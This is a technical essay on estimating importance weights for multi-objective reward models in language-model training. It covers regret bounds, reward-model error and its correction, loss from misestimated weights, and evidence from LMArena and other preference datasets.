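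√(uᵀ V⁻¹ u), where V = λI + Σ u uᵀ.

The sum runs over all comparisons up to and including this one, and λ is a small positive number that makes V invertible. If there is one feature, λ is 1 and the difference is always 1, the unfamiliarity falls from 0.71 for the first comparison to 0.30 for the tenth and 0.10 for the hundredth.

With many features, a pair can be unfamiliar even late in training if its responses differ in some new way. The elliptical potential lemma limits how often this can happen. The standard proof, which appears in *Optimistic Task Inference for Behavior Foundation Models* (2025), tracks the determinant of V. Each comparison multiplies the determinant by one plus the squared unfamiliarity of the pair, measured just before the comparison is added to V. If no u is longer than 1, the determinant after T comparisons is at most (λ + T/d)^d, so only a limited number of comparisons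 can multiply it by a large factor.

Carpentier, Vernade and Abbasi-Yadkori (2020), in *The Elliptical Potential Lemma Revisited*, state the result in the form that is useful here. The unfamiliarity of T comparisons adds up to at most

√(T d ln(1 + T/(dλ))).

With ten features and λ = 1, the average per comparison is at most 0.083 over 10,000 comparisons and 0.011 over a million. The total over T comparisons grows only slightly faster than √T, so the average shrinks almost as fast as 1/√T. Carpentier and colleagues also cite a one-feature example with the same growth, so no better rate holds in general.

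Two steps of Xiong and Singh's argument need small repairs. Zhu and colleagues assume that the developer collected the data in advance, but in the loop people's earlier answers affect which pairs they see next. Similar bounds exist for dueling bandits, where the data do depend on earlier answers, but they have larger logarithmic factors. The other step applies a concentration inequality as if round k's reward model were independent of the answers from round s, which are part of its training data. A bound that holds for all possible reward models at once would solve this, but would introduce factors that are polynomial in d or logarithmic.

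### Objectives that people rarely name

Only people who name an objective provide comparisons for its reward model. The probability of naming an objective is at least 1/(m e^B), so with m = 10 objectives and B = 2, each objective is guaranteed only about 135 of every 10,000 answers on average.

The proof accounts for this by multiplying the sum of errors by m e^B, which at B = 2 is 15 for two objectives and 74 for ten. Applying the factor to the squared errors and then taking the square root would reduce these factors to 3.8 and 8.6.

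An objective that people rarely name gets little data, so its reward model will be poor. If people rarely name it because it has little weight, the errors matter little. The errors do more harm if people care a great deal about the objective but rarely name it because the responses hardly differ on it. A developer can get more data by asking some people to judge a randomly chosen objective. These answers should be used to train the reward model but not to estimate the weights, because the people did not choose the objective themselves.

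### Reward models that stay fixed

If the developer never refits the reward models, the second term doesn't shrink. This is realistic because many developers download reward models instead of training their own. Xiong and Singh downloaded the reward models for the three objectives in their experiments.

The next table shows the 95% confidence interval for the helpfulness weight in the running example, calculated as if the fitted gaps were correct:

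| Answers | Interval when both gaps are correct | Interval when the helpfulness gap is 2.5 instead of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.60 to 0.82 | 0.54 to 0.73 |
| 1,000 | 0.68 to 0.75 | 0.60 to 0.66 |
| 10,000 | 0.70 to 0.72 | 0.62 to 0.64 |

The second interval still contains the true weight of 0.71 with 100 answers but not with 1,000, and further answers only make the developer more confident in the wrong value. The error from the gap exceeds the standard error after about 40 answers, so beyond that point improving the reward model helps more than collecting more answers.

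Refitting removes this floor only if the reward model can represent the true reward, as the theorem assumes. A model that can't distinguish a valid proof from a plausible one will misjudge differences in accuracy no matter how many comparisons it is refitted on.

### Random noise in the scores

A reward model can also be right on average but too high for some responses and too low for others. In the naming model, such errors distort the estimated weight less than consistent ones do. Suppose the true helpfulness gap is always 2, but the fitted gap is 1 for half of the pairs and 3 for the rest. The estimated weight is then 0.69 instead of 0.71.

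The naming model uses absolute gaps, so errors in the fitted gap do not average out when the true gap is close to zero. If two responses are equally harmless and the noise in the fitted gap has a standard deviation of 1, the absolute fitted gap is about 0.8 on average. The model then predicts that people will name harmlessness more often than they do, which lowers its estimated weight.

Noise has a larger effect in the regression on overall choices. Statisticians call this the errors-in-variables problem. The reliability of a fitted gap is the share of its variance that comes from real differences between responses:

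reliability = Var(D) / (Var(D) + Var(noise)).

A very large fitted gap usually comes partly from reward-model error, so the true gap, which is what people's choices respond to, tends to be smaller. In a linear regression with uncorrelated gaps, this error multiplies each coefficient by the reliability of its objective. If two objectives each have a true coefficient of 0.5 and reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, the fitted coefficients are 0.45 and 0.30, so the normalized weights are 0.6 and 0.4 instead of 0.5 each. Logistic regression gives nearly the same weights. If the true gaps have a standard deviation of 1, it shrinks both coefficients by only about another 2%.

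The distortion is worse when the objectives are positively correlated. If the true gaps in this example have a correlation of 0.7, the linear regression gives coefficients of 0.60 and 0.26, which normalize to weights of 0.70 and 0.30. The well-measured objective's coefficient is now above its true value because that objective also helps predict the gap on the other one.

A fitted weight depends partly on how well the developer can measure the objective. Length and politeness are presumably easier to score than factual accuracy, so the regression would tend to overstate how much people care about them.

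*Inference for Regression with Variables Generated by AI or Machine Learning* (Battaglia, Christensen and colleagues, 2024) studies the same problem in economics, where researchers often measure a variable with a machine-learning model and then treat its output as data. The paper proves that when measurement error and sampling error are of similar size, the usual confidence interval has about the right width but the wrong centre. In one application, a highly accurate classifier based on a language model marked which job advertisements offered remote work. Most of the usual estimates of the link between remote work and wages still fell outside the corrected confidence intervals.

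### Correcting the estimate

The easiest remedy is to calibrate each reward model on held-out comparisons. The developer fits the slope c_i in P = σ(c_i D̂_i), where D̂_i is the signed fitted gap, and multiplies every fitted gap on that objective by c_i. If the reward model gives 2.5 whenever the true gap is 2, the slope is 0.8, and the corrected gaps bring the helpfulness weight back to 0.71. About 150 such comparisons estimate the slope with a standard error of 0.1.

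Calibration also helps with random noise in the regression, because noise flattens the slope. In the example with reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, the slopes are close to those values, and a regression on the rescaled gaps gives equal weights again. But when the gaps have a correlation of 0.7, rescaling them one at a time only moves the weights from 0.70 and 0.30 to 0.61 and 0.39. A full correction requires predicting each true gap from all the fitted gaps.

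The slope can also change as training changes the model's responses, so the developer needs fresh comparisons from time to time. A small sample may be enough, since Battaglia and colleagues found in simulations that their correction worked well even when the labelled sample was much smaller than the main dataset.

Another approach is to score every response with several reward models and average the scores. If the gaps from two independently trained harmlessness models have a correlation of 0.6, each model has a reliability of about 0.6. Averaging five such models raises the reliability to 0.88. Running the same model five times doesn't help if it gives the same score each time.

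This approach fails when the models share mistakes, because their agreement then makes them look more reliable than they are. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) describes a similar problem in RewardBench, a popular test of reward models. GPT-4 supplied the correct answers for some of the test's difficult prompts, which favours reward models trained on GPT-4's preferences.

A developer who can't remove the error can still report it. Murphy and Topel (1985), in *Estimation and Inference in Two-Step Econometric Models*, warn that the usual standard errors of two-step estimates ignore the sampling error of the first step, which biases hypothesis tests even in large samples. They give a general method for calculating correct standard errors.

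Reward-model error can widen the interval considerably. In the running example, the same 100 people also provide the comparisons on each objective, 70 on helpfulness and 30 on harmlessness. Gaps estimated from these answers alone would have standard errors of 0.37 and 0.56. By the formula for two objectives, these become standard errors of 0.066 and 0.041 in the weight. Combined in quadrature with the 0.055 from the naming answers, they give a standard error of 0.095, which widens the 95% interval from 0.60–0.82 to 0.53–0.90. Two thirds of the variance comes from the reward models. Their share would usually be smaller in practice, since a reward model combines evidence from many pairs.

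Murphy and Topel's correction widens the interval without moving its centre, so it suits reward models that are imprecise because they were trained on little data. It can't correct for a model that consistently overestimates a gap.

The developer could instead fit the weights and the reward models together, by maximising the likelihood of both parts of every answer. Battaglia and colleagues tested a joint fit of this kind in simulations, and its estimates appeared unbiased, with confidence intervals of the right width. For importance weights, the main difficulty is that the naming probabilities depend on the product of a weight and a gap. When both are unknown, the log-likelihood is no longer concave, so a search can stop at a local maximum instead of the global one.

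A joint fit would also let mistakes in the naming model affect the reward models. If people name the most visible difference regardless of what they value, the joint fit may change the gaps to match their answers. Xiong and Singh's procedure avoids this because it fits the reward models only to people's judgements of which response is better on the named objective.

### How accurate reward models are

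Benchmarks for reward models measure how often the model gives the better response a higher score. This accuracy can be converted into a rough reliability ρ. If the true gaps and the noise are both normally distributed with mean zero, then

accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(√ρ)/π.

*HelpSteer3-Preference* gives the best scores that reward models had reached on several benchmarks by May 2025. The last column applies the formula to them:

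| Benchmark | Best accuracy | Implied reliability |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | above 95% | above 0.97 |
| RM-Bench | 70.1% | 0.35 |
| JudgeBench | 64.3% | 0.19 |
| RM-Bench, hard subset | 56.1% | 0.04 |

Reward models have probably improved since then. The newer benchmarks are deliberately difficult, so reliability on ordinary pairs should be higher than the figures in the lower rows. But reliability still varies enough to distort the estimated weights. If two objectives had equal true weights and uncorrelated gaps, and their reward models had the reliabilities in the first two rows, the regression would give weights of about 0.74 and 0.26.

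RewardBench 2 is a harder successor to RewardBench. According to *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), it has 1,865 cases, most of which ask for the best of four responses, so random guessing is right 25% of the time instead of 50%. Its separate subsets for areas such as factuality and safety are useful for weight estimation because differences in accuracy between objectives distort the weights more than uniformly low accuracy does.

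*RewardBench 2* (2025) concludes that high benchmark accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for good RLHF results, which also depend on the training setup. Another reason not to rely on accuracy when estimating weights is that it ignores the size of the gaps. Doubling every gap would leave a reward model's accuracy unchanged but lower the helpfulness weight in the running example from 0.71 to 0.61.

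## What a wrong weight costs the trained model

A developer who trains on the estimated weights α̂ instead of the true weights α* gets the best model for slightly wrong weights. The loss is how far this model's total reward, after the KL penalty, falls below that of a model trained on α*, with both totals computed using α*. Xiong and Singh don't bound this loss for a weighted sum, but two bounds follow in a few lines if the reward models are accurate.

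### Two bounds for a weighted sum

Let π* be the best policy under the true weights and π̂ the best under the estimated ones. Write R_i(π) for a policy's average score on objective i. For any policy, switching from α̂ to α* changes the penalised total by Σ (α_i* − α̂_i) R_i(π), because the penalty stays the same. Under α̂, π* can't beat π̂, so

loss ≤ Σ (α_i* − α̂_i)(R_i(π*) − R_i(π̂)).

Two average scores differ by at most B, so the loss is at most B times the sum of the absolute errors in the weights, which is B‖α̂ − α*‖₁.

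The second bound uses the closed form of the best policy. Substituting it into the penalised total under the true weights gives, for any policy π,

total = β ln Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*),

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities in π* sum to 1. (The preprint's appendix uses a similar identity but omits a factor of β.) The first term is the same for every policy and the second is zero for π*, so the loss is exactly β · KL(π̂ ‖ π*).

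The two policies differ only because the weight errors change each response's total by h(y) = Σ (α_i* − α̂_i) r_i(y). Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality for bounded quantities, shows that the divergence is at most the squared range of h/β, divided by 8. Since the weight errors sum to zero, the range of h is at most B‖α̂ − α*‖₁. This gives

loss ≤ B²‖α̂ − α*‖₁² / (8β).

Suppose B = 1, β = 0.1, and each of two weights is off by 0.1. The absolute errors add up to 0.2, so the first bound is 0.2 and the second is 0.05. With these values of B and β, the second bound is smaller as long as each weight is off by less than 0.4.

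Losses can come close to either bound. Suppose response A scores 1 on helpfulness and 0 on harmlessness, B scores the reverse, and the reference policy gives them equally often. The true weights are 0.4 and 0.6, but the developer estimates 0.5 and 0.5. The best model would give B 88% of the time, but the trained model gives it 50%. The loss is 0.043, close to the bound of 0.05. A and B tie under the estimated weights, so without a penalty, training might settle on A every time and lose the full 0.2.

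### Why small errors cost little

The loss is small because the model trained on the wrong weights is still near the maximum of the correctly weighted objective, which is nearly flat there. Doubling a small weight error roughly quadruples the loss, because it doubles both the change in the policy and the loss per unit of change. For small errors, the loss is approximately the variance of h(y) across the model's responses, divided by 2β. An error that changes every response's total equally causes no loss.

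The car example shows how the penalty affects this. The true weights are again 0.8 and 0.2, and the reference policy gives the two responses equally often:

| Fitted weight on helpfulness | Loss at β = 1 | Loss at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.007 | 0.0001 |
| 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| 0.3 | 0.19 | 0.90 |

At β = 0.1 the model nearly always gives whichever response has the higher total. An error in the weight has almost no effect if it doesn't change which response that is, but an error that takes the weight below 0.4, where the responses tie, loses nearly the whole difference between them. A stronger penalty makes the loss more gradual. For a developer who trains with a weak penalty, the size of the weight's confidence interval therefore matters less than whether the ranking of common pairs of responses changes within it.

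The weight error shrinks like 1/√n with n answers, so the bound on the loss, which is quadratic in that error, shrinks like 1/n. Collecting a hundred times as many answers therefore cuts the weight error by a factor of about 10 and the bound by a factor of about 100. In the running example, where both gaps are 2 and 70% of people name helpfulness, the bound averages about 0.06 after 100 answers and 0.0006 after 10,000 (with B = 2 and β = 0.1).

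The total can fall only slightly even when the score on one objective changes a lot. In the example with responses A and B, the average harmlessness score falls from 0.88 to 0.50. The gain in helpfulness offsets most of this drop, and the penalty is also smaller because the model stays closer to the reference policy. The total loss of 0.043 is a poor measure of the damage for someone who cares mainly about harmful responses. Comparing the average score on each objective at both ends of the weight's confidence interval would show such a change.

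### When a wrong weight helps

These bounds assume accurate rewards. If a reward model is wrong and the developer uses it both to fit the weights and to train the language model, the error in the weight can partly cancel the error in the reward.

In the running example, a helpfulness model that makes every gap 25% too large lowers the fitted weight from 0.71 to 0.63. Training with this lower weight and the inflated reward gives true helpfulness an effective weight of 0.68, whereas using the correct weight of 0.71 with the same reward would give it 0.76. The lower weight is therefore better for training with the inflated reward, because it was fitted to the same inflated gaps.

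With overall choices, the error cancels completely because the regression divides the helpfulness coefficient by 1.25 and training multiplies it by 1.25. This works only if the error is a constant factor. If the reward model overrates long answers but not short ones, no single weight can correct the distortion. The cancellation also fails if the developer later replaces the reward model but keeps the old weights.

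### When the total is not a weighted sum

For other aggregation exponents, the weights determine the shape of the target set, the region of average scores that count as good enough. Xiong and Singh's Lemma C.2 states that an error in the weights moves this set by at most

m^(3/2) · B · ‖α̂ − α*‖_∞ / |p|,

where ‖α̂ − α*‖_∞ is the largest error in any weight. With two objectives, B = 1 and errors of 0.1, the limit is 0.28 at p = 1, 0.57 at p = 0.5 and 2.8 at p = 0.1. The last figure is useless, because no two points in the square of possible scores are more than 1.41 apart.

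The factor 1/|p| comes from undoing the power in the formula. The proof first bounds the change in Σ α_i z_i^p, then bounds the change in the scores needed to compensate. When p is close to zero, z^p hardly depends on z. For example, raising a score from 0.5 to 1 raises z^0.1 only from 0.93 to 1. A small change in the sum can therefore require a large change in the scores.

Much of this growth comes from the proof, which treats the weight errors as if they all pushed the sum in the same direction. They actually sum to zero, and as p approaches zero their effects on the sum nearly cancel. The next table shows how the total changes for a model with average scores of 3 on helpfulness and 1 on harmlessness, along with the lemma's limit for B = 3:

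| Aggregation exponent | Total at weights 0.7 and 0.3 | Total at weights 0.8 and 0.2 | Limit in Lemma C.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.40 | 2.60 | 0.85 |
| 0.1 | 2.18 | 2.43 | 8.5 |
| −1 | 1.88 | 2.14 | 0.85 |
| −10 | 1.13 | 1.17 | 0.085 |
| −100 | 1.012 | 1.016 | 0.0085 |

The total and the set's movement are different but closely related quantities. If a model's total falls short by some amount, raising every score by that amount always makes up the difference. At p = 0.1 the total changes by 0.25, so with two objectives this model is at most 0.35 from the new target set, compared with a limit of 8.5. The weights matter about as much near p = 0 as at p = 1, unless one of the scores is close to zero.

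In the bottom rows, the weights lose their effect. When p is very negative, the lowest score dominates the sum, and the total is approximately that score multiplied by w^(1/p), where w is its weight. At p = −100, weights of 0.2 and 0.3 give factors of 1.016 and 1.012. As p approaches −∞, both factors approach 1 and the total approaches the lowest score.

This holds only while every weight is positive. For negative p, the lemma can fail when a weight is near zero, as with the jump described earlier for p = −100. At p = −2, with B and the threshold both equal to 1, changing the weights from (0, 1) to (0.01, 0.99) moves part of the set's boundary by about 0.25, while the lemma's bound is 0.014. A developer who wants to protect the worst objective can use a rough estimate of its weight as long as that estimate isn't zero.

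### Guarantees for the whole loop

Theorems 5.4 and 5.5 combine the errors in the weights, the reward models and the search for a good policy. They bound how much further the result after T rounds is from the target than the best policy's result would be. The bound falls like 1/√T for consensus, where the developer wants to satisfy every group (Theorem 5.4), and like T^(−1/(2q)) for the combined shortfall with exponent q (Theorem 5.5).

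At q = 1 the two rates are the same. Higher values of q, which give more attention to the worst-served group, have much weaker guarantees:

| q | T^(−1/(2q)) after 10,000 rounds | Increase in rounds needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 4 times |
| 2 | 0.10 | 16 times |
| 4 | 0.32 | 256 times |

The slower rate is 1/√T raised to the power 1/q, and 1/q is also the outer exponent in the formula for the combined shortfall. This rate is an upper limit, so training for the worst-served group may be faster than this.

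Estimating the weights doesn't worsen these rates. If the weight error in round t is proportional to 1/√t, then by Lemma C.2, the error in the target set shrinks at the same rate, and its average over T rounds is proportional to 1/√T. The quadratic bound for a weighted sum would make this part of the error even smaller, but the reward models would still limit the overall rate.

The theorems assume that the developer knows p and the threshold c, and Xiong and Singh leave learning p to future work. A wrong value of p can matter more than a moderate error in the importance weights. In the earlier example with a running average of (3, 1) and equal importance weights, the training weight on harmlessness is 0.50 at p = 1 and 0.68 at p = −1. A developer who assumes a weighted sum (p = 1) when people care more about the weaker objective (p = −1) would set this training weight 0.18 too low, even with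 perfect importance weights.

The threshold has a similar effect when p is below 1. As p → −∞, raising the threshold from 3 to 4 changes the training weights from 0 and 1 to 0.25 and 0.75, because helpfulness is then below the threshold too. People's answers about which objective differs most contain no information about the threshold, so the developer has to choose it some other way.

Shapira and colleagues describe an algorithm that avoids committing to one aggregation rule by building a portfolio of policies. For any rule in a wide range, at least one policy in the portfolio is approximately optimal. People can then compare a few finished models instead of choosing a value of p in advance, though somebody still has to pick a model.

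### The experiments

Xiong and Singh tested the projection method on Meta's open-weight language model Llama 2 7B, with prompts from Anthropic-HH, a public dataset of conversations labelled for helpfulness and harmlessness. They used three downloaded reward models. The offline loop ran for seven iterations. Each iteration estimated the current policy's expected rewards from 100 samples, then recombined the single-objective models using the new training weights.

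The projection method was compared with multi-objective decoding (MOD), which also combines single-objective models as it generates a response but keeps the weights fixed. In one set of results, MOD matched or beat the projection method in the first three settings listed.

Ties are unsurprising when the model already scores about equally on both objectives. The direction to the target set is then close to the importance weights, so the two methods train on nearly the same sum. The projection method can help more when one objective lags and p is well below 1.

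Sampling error also limits what such a comparison can show. If the scores have a standard deviation of 1, an average of 100 of them has a standard error of 0.1, so a difference of a few hundredths between two methods could easily be chance.

These results are about training on a nonlinear total with hand-set weights. The practical algorithm in the February 2025 preprint doesn't estimate the weights, and the abstract of Xiong and Singh's ICML version doesn't mention testing the estimator.

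The same set-up could provide one. A researcher could treat each hand-set weight vector as α*, simulate the objectives that people would name, fit α̂ to the simulated answers and train a model with it. Comparing α̂ with α* would take far less computation than comparing the rewards of the trained models. If total scores have a standard deviation of 1, distinguishing a loss of 0.01 from zero at two standard errors takes about 80,000 responses from each model. The simulation would test the fitting procedure and the reward models, but real answers would still be needed to test whether the model correctly describes how people name objectives.

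## What weights fitted to real choices have shown

In a small study of driving styles, Basu and colleagues asked people to name a feature as well as make a choice. Most evidence on fitted weights comes only from overall choices, which existing datasets already record.

### Weights for peer reviews

Taechoyotin and Acuna fitted weights to people's choices and then used those weights to train a model. People read pairs of reviews of the same scientific paper, some written by human reviewers and some by AI systems, and voted for the better one overall or called a tie. Nine scores described each review. Eight measured how much of the review went to things such as criticism, examples or suggestions, divided by its number of sentences. The ninth, METEOR, comes from machine translation research and measures how much wording the review shares with the manuscript.

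They tried several ways of fitting the weights. These are five of the nine coefficients from three of the fits, with F1, a measure of predictive accuracy that runs from 0 to 1:

| Aspect | Logistic regression | Model with ties, no negative weights | Each vote as an inequality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | −0.74 | 0 | 0.38 |
| Criticism | −0.20 | 0 | 0.79 |
| Importance and relevance | −0.14 | 0.23 | 0.26 |
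| Suggestions and solutions | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Overlap with the manuscript | 1.21 | 19.09 | 2.27 |
| F1 | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.36 |

Criticism has a negative weight in the first fit, no weight in the second and the second-largest weight in the third. Taechoyotin and Acuna concluded that people do not favour criticism, perhaps because it comes across as negative, but the fits are too inconsistent to establish this. The cross-validation also used only 130 samples, which is very few for nine weights.

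They kept the second fit, which predicted best. Rescaled so that the weights sum to 9, it gives 8.67 to overlap, 0.16 to suggestions, 0.11 to importance and 0.01 to each other objective. Some of this imbalance comes from differences in scale, because the average human review scores only 0.026 on overlap but 0.175 on suggestions. Even so, overlap accounts for about four fifths of that review's weighted total.

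Taechoyotin and Acuna then trained one model on the fitted weights and another on equal weights. The first model's reviews scored 0.063 on overlap, against 0.034 for the second, but they were long, repetitive and hard to follow. Taechoyotin and Acuna judged the equal-weights model better, based on their own reading rather than a blind test. This is still a poor result for weights meant to reflect what people want.

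Review length is a likely explanation. The first eight scores are divided by the number of sentences, which largely removes the effect of length, whereas overlap rises as a review covers more of the manuscript. If voters preferred longer reviews, only the overlap score could easily reflect that preference.

### When an objective is missing

The regression can only credit the objectives on its list. If people care about something else, its influence passes to whichever listed objectives tend to rise and fall with it. In a linear regression with one listed objective and one missing one, the fitted coefficient is

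w₁ + b · w₂,

where w₁ and w₂ are the true coefficients of the listed and the missing objective, and b is how much the missing gap rises, on average, when the listed gap rises by 1.

Suppose people care equally about accuracy and length, with a coefficient of 0.6 on each, and don't care about warmth. The gap between two answers' scores has a standard deviation of 1 on each objective. Warm answers tend to be longer, so the gaps in warmth and length have a correlation of 0.5, and accuracy is unrelated to both. A developer who lists only accuracy and warmth gets a coefficient of 0.6 on accuracy and 0 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 on warmth, which gives weights of 0.67 and 0.33. Logistic regression shrinks both coefficients by about 4% but leaves the weights the same. The developer would then train a warmer model, which nobody wanted. Collecting more comparisons would make the estimate of 0.33 more precise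 but wouldn't bring it closer to the true weight of zero.

If a missing objective is unrelated to the listed ones, it acts as extra noise in people's choices. This noise lowers the fitted scale but hardly changes the weights.

The best evidence on length comes from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), a website where people submit a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote. The site ranks the models using a Bradley–Terry regression with one coefficient for each model. In August 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang added differences in length and in three kinds of formatting to the regression (*Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*). They divided the difference in length by the combined length, so a 20-token difference counts as 0.02 between answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but as 0.33 between answers of 20 and 40 tokens. Length had by far the largest coefficient of the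 four style features. Controlling for style moved GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini below most of the leading models of the time and raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet substantially.

Because the regression gives each model its own coefficient, it is less likely to attribute the effect of one model's greater knowledge to length. These coefficients can't account for differences in quality among a single model's answers, which the regression may still attribute to length. As Li and colleagues point out, an answer that reasons step by step may be both longer and better.

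In April 2025, Chen, Chiang and colleagues, in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, added the number of emojis and the tone of each answer, as classified by a language model. They also repeated the fit without length and formatting, which makes it a real case of a missing objective:

| Tone | With length and formatting | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Very positive | 0.029 | 0.042 |
| Positive | 0.015 | 0.026 |
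| Neutral | −0.026 | −0.046 |
| Negative | −0.043 | −0.052 |

Both fits use the same votes, but the estimated advantage of a very positive tone over a neutral one grows from 0.054 in the first to 0.088 in the second, an increase of about 60%. The second estimate includes some of the effect of length, which had a coefficient of 0.238 in the first fit.

Sometimes the missing objective is outside the text, as with response speed. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a similar leaderboard that also controls for loading time. LMArena's public data don't include speed. In *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs*, Caoui (2025) found that LMArena's users liked reasoning models less than other models with equal benchmark scores, and attributed this to their slower responses. If that is right, the negative coefficient on reasoning reflects users' dislike of waiting.

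A developer can include length in the regression without rewarding it in training, by dropping its coefficient after fitting and rescaling the others to sum to 1. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) does something similar for an automated judge that favours long answers. It fits a regression that includes the length difference, then predicts which answer the judge would prefer if both were equally long.

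An objective that nobody has thought of is harder to control for. *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) scores pairs of generated images on a list of written criteria, fits a sparse logistic regression to people's choices, and drops the criteria whose weight is zero. To find criteria missing from the list, it then looks for difficult pairs, proposes new criteria based on the failures, and fits again.

### Qualities discovered in the data

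In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) learn features from the data instead of starting with a list of objectives. They turn the difference between two responses into a list of numbers (a text embedding) and train a sparse autoencoder on these differences. The autoencoder is a small neural network that describes each difference using about 4 of 32 features. A language model then reads examples with high values of a feature and describes that feature in words. A logistic regression estimates how each feature affects people's choices when response length is held constant.

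They did this for seven datasets, leaving out prompts with an objectively correct answer. The results include these changes in the predicted win rate when a response has the feature:

| Dataset | Feature | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Headings, lists and bold text | +19% |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31% |
| Anthropic-HH | Engages with a violent or illegal request | −14% |
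| Community Alignment | Concrete steps instead of advice on mindset | +17% |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34% |
| Reddit | Informal language or slang | +7% |

Predictive accuracy was measured by AUC, the chance that a fit ranks a randomly chosen win above a randomly chosen loss. AUC averaged 0.672 for the features and 0.766 for a reward model trained on the same choices, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The features therefore capture about two thirds of the reward model's improvement over guessing. The rest must come from qualities that the list omits or the features measure badly, so even weights on features drawn from the data can suffer from the problem in the previous section.

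The same feature can have opposite weights in different datasets. Flippant jokes raise the win rate on Reddit and LMArena and lower it on Anthropic-HH. LMArena's voters strongly prefer an informal tone, but informality has the largest negative effect in PRISM, a dataset of conversations about values and controversial topics. Developers often mix such datasets in training, and a single informality weight fitted to the mixture would mostly reflect how many comparisons came from each dataset.

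### Is a negative weight real?

The two largest negative effects in the table have different explanations. In the LMArena pairs behind the −31% for refusals, Movva and colleagues found that one response had usually been right to refuse a toxic request, while the other often complied. Voters overwhelmingly chose the response that did not refuse. The negative weight reflects a real preference, though probably not one a developer wants to train on. When Movva and colleagues reversed up to 1,000 of these votes, a reward model's accuracy on the safety questions in RewardBench 2 rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing gives 25%, and its other scores did not fall noticeably.

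The −34% for sustainability looks like an artefact. The examples suggest that annotators disliked these answers because sustainability had nothing to do with what the user had asked. Hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation, since three quarters of the annotators described themselves as politically left or centre. A reward model trained on these choices might wrongly penalise sustainability where it is relevant.

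Omitting an objective from the regression can also turn another objective's weight from positive to negative. Suppose people like concise wording, with a coefficient of 0.2, and like information more, with a coefficient of 0.6. Concise answers usually contain less information, so suppose also that the gaps in conciseness and information between the compared answers have a correlation of −0.5, and that each gap has a standard deviation of 1. If the regression leaves out information, the coefficient on conciseness is about 0.2 − 0.5 × 0.6 = −0.1, which would wrongly imply that people dislike concise wording.

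Ruling out negative weights would set the weights on refusals, sustainability and conciseness all to zero, although each calls for a different response. The developer should correct or remove the votes against refusals, restrict the sustainability score to prompts where it is relevant, and, for conciseness, add information to the regression.

Constraining the coefficients to be non-negative is better than shifting them until none is negative. Taechoyotin and Acuna rescaled each fit by subtracting its smallest coefficient from all nine. In the logistic regression, this changed the coefficient for criticism from −0.20 to 0.66 and lowered F1 from 0.43 to 0.33, because adding a constant to every coefficient changes their ratios. The fit they kept was unaffected only because its smallest coefficient was already zero.

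### Weights that change with the prompt

People may also want different things from different prompts. Chen and colleagues found that very negative answers on LMArena beat neutral ones 54% of the time. They suggest this comes from prompts such as "Roast me", where the user asked for an insult.

Caoui builds such changes into the regression. His preliminary draft uses LMArena votes from mid-2024 and mid-2025, about 129,000 of them on English prompts. He represents each prompt as 3,072 numbers, then uses a statistical method to reduce these to a few, selected for their relation to people's choices. Every coefficient is a baseline plus a linear combination of those few numbers, so similar prompts get similar weights.

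Some coefficients change sign depending on the type of request. Complex language makes answers more attractive in mathematics and coding but less so for most requests for practical guidance. Answers from models with high scores on coding benchmarks do better on technical prompts and worse on writing, casual conversation and requests for information. Tables, lists and bold text help most when people want information or practical guidance.

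If the developer fits one set of weights anyway, the result depends on the mix of prompts. According to Caoui, mathematics and coding made up 21% of English-language votes on LMArena but only 5.1% of ChatGPT conversations in 2025. Suppose the coefficient on complex language is 0.4 for technical prompts and −0.1 for all others. A single fit gives roughly the average across prompts, which is about zero on LMArena and −0.07 on ChatGPT. A developer who fitted the weight on LMArena votes would wrongly conclude that people don't care about complex language.

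Rubrics face the same problem. A rubric is a list of criteria for judging responses, often written for a single prompt, so the weights have to vary by prompt too. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) compares three sets of weights on one benchmark: equal weights, the official weights supplied with the rubrics, and weights from a small neural network trained on labelled pairs. The official weights did worse than equal weights in four of ten settings and no better in two others. The learned weights improved performance, but they need labelled data and overfit easily.

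Other recent methods don't use human choices. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) has a language model compare the importance of every pair of criteria, which raised accuracy in predicting preferences by up to 5.79% over equal weights. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), the model to be trained scores responses on a 329-item rubric and also ranks them, and a regression finds the weights that explain its rankings. Many of the items hardly ever apply, so the rankings provide little evidence about their weights. These methods are cheap and may predict people's choices well, but they estimate a language model's priorities, and checking whether people share those priorities requires data on human choices.

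### Two people, one set of weights

Suppose one person has weights of 0.8 on helpfulness and 0.2 on harmlessness, and another has the reverse. Both choose with a scale of 1. They judge two pairs of responses many times:

- In the first pair, one response leads by 4 on helpfulness and trails by 4 on harmlessness. The first person chooses it 92% of the time and the second 8%.
- In the second pair, one response leads by 1 on both objectives. Both people choose it 73% of the time.

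A developer who pools the answers sees shares of 50% and 73%. Weights of 0.5 and 0.5 with a scale of 1 reproduce these shares exactly, but they give each person a 50% chance of choosing either response in the first pair, where each has a strong and predictable preference. If the reference policy gives both responses equally often, a model trained on these weights would give each person the response they prefer only half the time.

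If one group is larger, the pooled weights needn't equal the average of the individual weights either. Let 80% of people have the first person's weights and 20% the second's, so the average weight on helpfulness is 0.68. The fitted weight depends on how far apart the responses in the first pair are:

| Lead on helpfulness and deficit on harmlessness | Share choosing the more helpful response | Fitted weight on helpfulness |
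|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59% | 0.68 |
| 4 | 75% | 0.64 |
| 10 | 80% | 0.57 |

When the gaps are large, nearly everyone follows their own priorities, and the share of people who choose the more helpful response levels off at 80%. A single set of weights can explain why the other 20% choose the less helpful one only if it weights the two objectives almost equally.

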